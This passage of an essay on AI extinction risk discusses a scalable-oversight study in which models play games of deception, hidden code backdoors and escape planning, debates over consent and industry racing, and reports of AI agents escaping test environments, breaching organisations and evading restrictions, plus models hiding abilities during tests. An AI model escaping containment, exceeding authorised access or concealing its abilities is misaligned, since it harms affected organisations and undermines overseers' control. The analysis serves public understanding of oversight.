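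They studied scalable oversight, in which people use a weaker AI system that they trust to supervise a stronger one that they don't. In their model a "Guard" plays against a "Houdini" that is trying to get past it. Each has an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, then:

chance that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(H − G)/400</sup>)

The Guard has a 1 in 2 chance of winning if its rating equals the Houdini's, and a 1 in 11 chance if the Houdini is rated 400 points higher.

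People could also work in stages, using a trusted model to check a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose a Guard has a 200-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and people want to control a system 500 points more capable than the first Guard. If each extra point of general ability adds one point to both players' ratings, the formula gives:

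| Stages | Guard's lead at each stage | Chance of success at each stage | Chance that every stage succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −300 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | −50 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | +33 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | +75 | 61% | 14% |

Two stages work best here, but oversight still fails more than four times out of five.

To find realistic ratings, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games. In Mafia, a hidden traitor tries to avoid detection by five villagers. In Debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another tries to find it. In Wargames, a model at an imaginary company plans its escape. They then calculated how often oversight with the best number of stages would succeed against a model 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

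| Game | Oversight succeeds | Oversight fails |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Mafia | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% | 90.6% |

The result for Debate looks better than it is, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time.

*AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (The Guardian, May 2025) reported that Tegmark had found a 90 per cent probability that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The main text of Tegmark's paper contains no such estimate and leaves estimating the Compton constant to future work with more realistic games. The figure may come from the failure rates for Backdoor Code and Wargames, which are both about 90 per cent.

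If the 90 per cent figure is right, oversight would fail nine times out of ten in a simple game against a much stronger model that is already trying to defeat it. The models misbehaved because the researchers had told them to. The calculation assumes that the stages are independent and that the trends measured in existing models continue for stronger ones. It does not estimate the chance that anyone will build a superintelligence, that it would try to escape, or that people would die if it did. The failure rate could also be higher than 90 per cent, because the paper finds that oversight generally gets harder as the gap in ability grows.

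Engels and colleagues also point out that the danger would return with each new system. If the chance of losing control were 10 per cent a year, humanity would more likely than not lose it within seven years.

Tegmark wants companies to calculate the Compton constant because "it's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". The calculation would force them to state their assumptions, which critics could then challenge. But a precise number from a weak model can reassure people too much, as the first collider bounds did.

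### Whose permission?

Häggström compares an AI company to a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car, so sensible passengers refuse. He thinks AI companies have three reasons to be more careful than the driver. Nobody knows the probability of catastrophe from AI, both the possible benefits and the number of lives at stake are vastly greater, and AI companies, unlike the driver, do not ask the people they put at risk.

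The second difference is open to dispute, because larger benefits might justify a larger risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in return for advanced AI, and gives his own as 2 per cent. He argues that humanity already faces many other threats and that AI might save us from them. Häggström, who discusses Aaronson's view, gives no figure for his own limit but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double digits.

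A personal limit cannot justify imposing the risk on others. Häggström wants collective consent, which would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He wrote in 2025 that no such elections had taken place.

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. Their awareness of the danger does not mean they agreed to it. Americans are also only about 4 per cent of the people who would bear the risk, so even if electing a government that wants to win the AI race counts as consent, it does not cover everyone else.

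### How competition affected company decisions

Company leaders acknowledge the danger. According to Häggström, Amodei has put it at between 10 and 25 per cent. Häggström suggests four reasons why they continue: they think someone else would do it anyway, they believe humanity will be better off if their own company is first, they are confident that they can handle the problem, and the market rewards them. Worries about who would control AI also added to the number of competitors. OpenAI began because its founders distrusted DeepMind, and Anthropic and later xAI began because their founders distrusted OpenAI.

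The best evidence that competition changed a safety decision is Anthropic's written policy. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Historians rarely find a company's safety commitment tied so openly to the position of its rivals. The change means that Anthropic expected competition to limit what it would do for safety, though it does not prove that the company skipped any particular test.

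Yet both companies paused some work later that year. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. According to Axios, OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic had found that its own models had breached three organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

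After another agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause other training and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra because, in tests, it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

These pauses show that companies can stop some work even with rivals close behind. But they were mostly short or partial. They followed specific failures, and nobody paused because of a 10 per cent estimate alone. LeCun considers such failures "totally preventable" and blames bad design.

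On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

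Irving thought the proposal did not go far enough. According to SMARTmania, he said that companies exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination, and that they could stop on their own. Stopping would not prevent a rival from building something dangerous, but it would remove the company's own share of the risk, as declining to make a dangerous virus would for a laboratory. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic can evidently work together. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic among its co-authors. Meanwhile, both companies kept releasing new models to win customers, according to Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*.

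The US government has mostly encouraged AI developers to keep going. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI wins". Asked whether the administration shared the fear of extinction within a decade, Kelly Loeffler, head of the Small Business Administration, answered that "we are in a race with China", though she added that the administration wanted to manage AI responsibly. TVW reports that Trump has signed orders limiting state regulation, and that intelligence agencies check new models before release only if developers agree.

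Häggström thinks people who cite China as a reason to race overlook that Chinese leaders are probably no more eager than American leaders to destroy the world. That is a good reason to seek an agreement, but it does not remove the fear that the other side will cheat or misjudge the danger.

Investors add to the pressure. An opinion article on Common Dreams says that Anthropic has gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, leaving its founders and employees with shares worth $433 billion. If those figures are right, pausing could lose the people who decide on it a great deal of money. But Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up his shares "in a heartbeat" for a 1 per cent better chance of survival.

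### Is the comparison with 1945 fair?

Häggström notices similar wording in two reports. The physicists who studied atmospheric ignition ended theirs by calling further work highly desirable, and OpenAI wrote in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". In his account, both projects went ahead despite unanswered questions. But the physicists wrote that sentence in 1946, a year after the Trinity test, so it cannot show what the people in charge had read before the explosion.

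The physicists could also calculate a worst case from an established theory, whereas AI developers have no agreed theory that predicts what a superintelligence would try to do or whether people could control it. The estimates of 10 or 50 per cent and LeCun's estimate of nearly zero all come from judgement.

Companies test their models before releasing them, but Häggström gives three reasons why testing cannot provide a similar bound. Testers cannot try every situation a model will meet. A sufficiently capable model might hide its abilities during the test. Testers also have to run the model before they know whether it is safe to run. The first problem applies to almost any product, while the other two matter only if a model can already deceive or manipulate people.

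One successful test was also much more informative for the atomic bomb in 1945 than it is for AI. The same physics applied to every similar bomb, so after Trinity there was little reason to fear that the next one would ignite the air. Each new AI model has different abilities from the last, so the fact that GPT-4 caused no catastrophe is weak evidence that a superintelligence would not cause one.

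An article in Mint points to another difference, calling the two undertakings "polar opposites" because the US government started the Manhattan Project and oversaw all of it. War on the Rocks makes a similar point about nuclear weapons today. Voters elect the president who can order the use of these weapons, and Congress can remove him. The heads of AI companies are unelected and answer to investors. The armed forces also guard nuclear weapons closely, whereas AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models.

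These are real differences, but government control in 1945 did not give the public a say. The project was secret, and there is no evidence that anyone explained the ignition risk to Roosevelt or Truman. People today at least know what some developers fear, and can vote or protest. However, in 1945 the government could have stopped the work with a single order, while stopping AI development would require action against several companies and an agreement with other countries.

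Kluth thinks that Cold War metaphors eventually fail because a bomb has no goals, whereas an AI system might act by itself and might not share the human instinct to avoid catastrophe. The Common Dreams article argues that critics overstate many of the differences. It concludes that scientists had considerable influence over the bomb and therefore a responsibility to use that influence. Joseph Rotblat and Coxon both left their work, and Coxon publicly explained why, whereas Rotblat had to keep his reasons to himself.

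An article in Homeland Security Newswire accepts that AI differs from the bomb but argues that developers should still follow the example of the scientists who, in 1942, investigated a frightening hypothesis until the evidence could support a decision. The article asks the same of Amodei, who warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet. Häggström thinks developers should have to demonstrate that the risk is small before they release a model. Both demands apply to Amodei because he gave the warning and also heads a company that builds the systems. His company also has access to models and test results that outsiders cannot examine.
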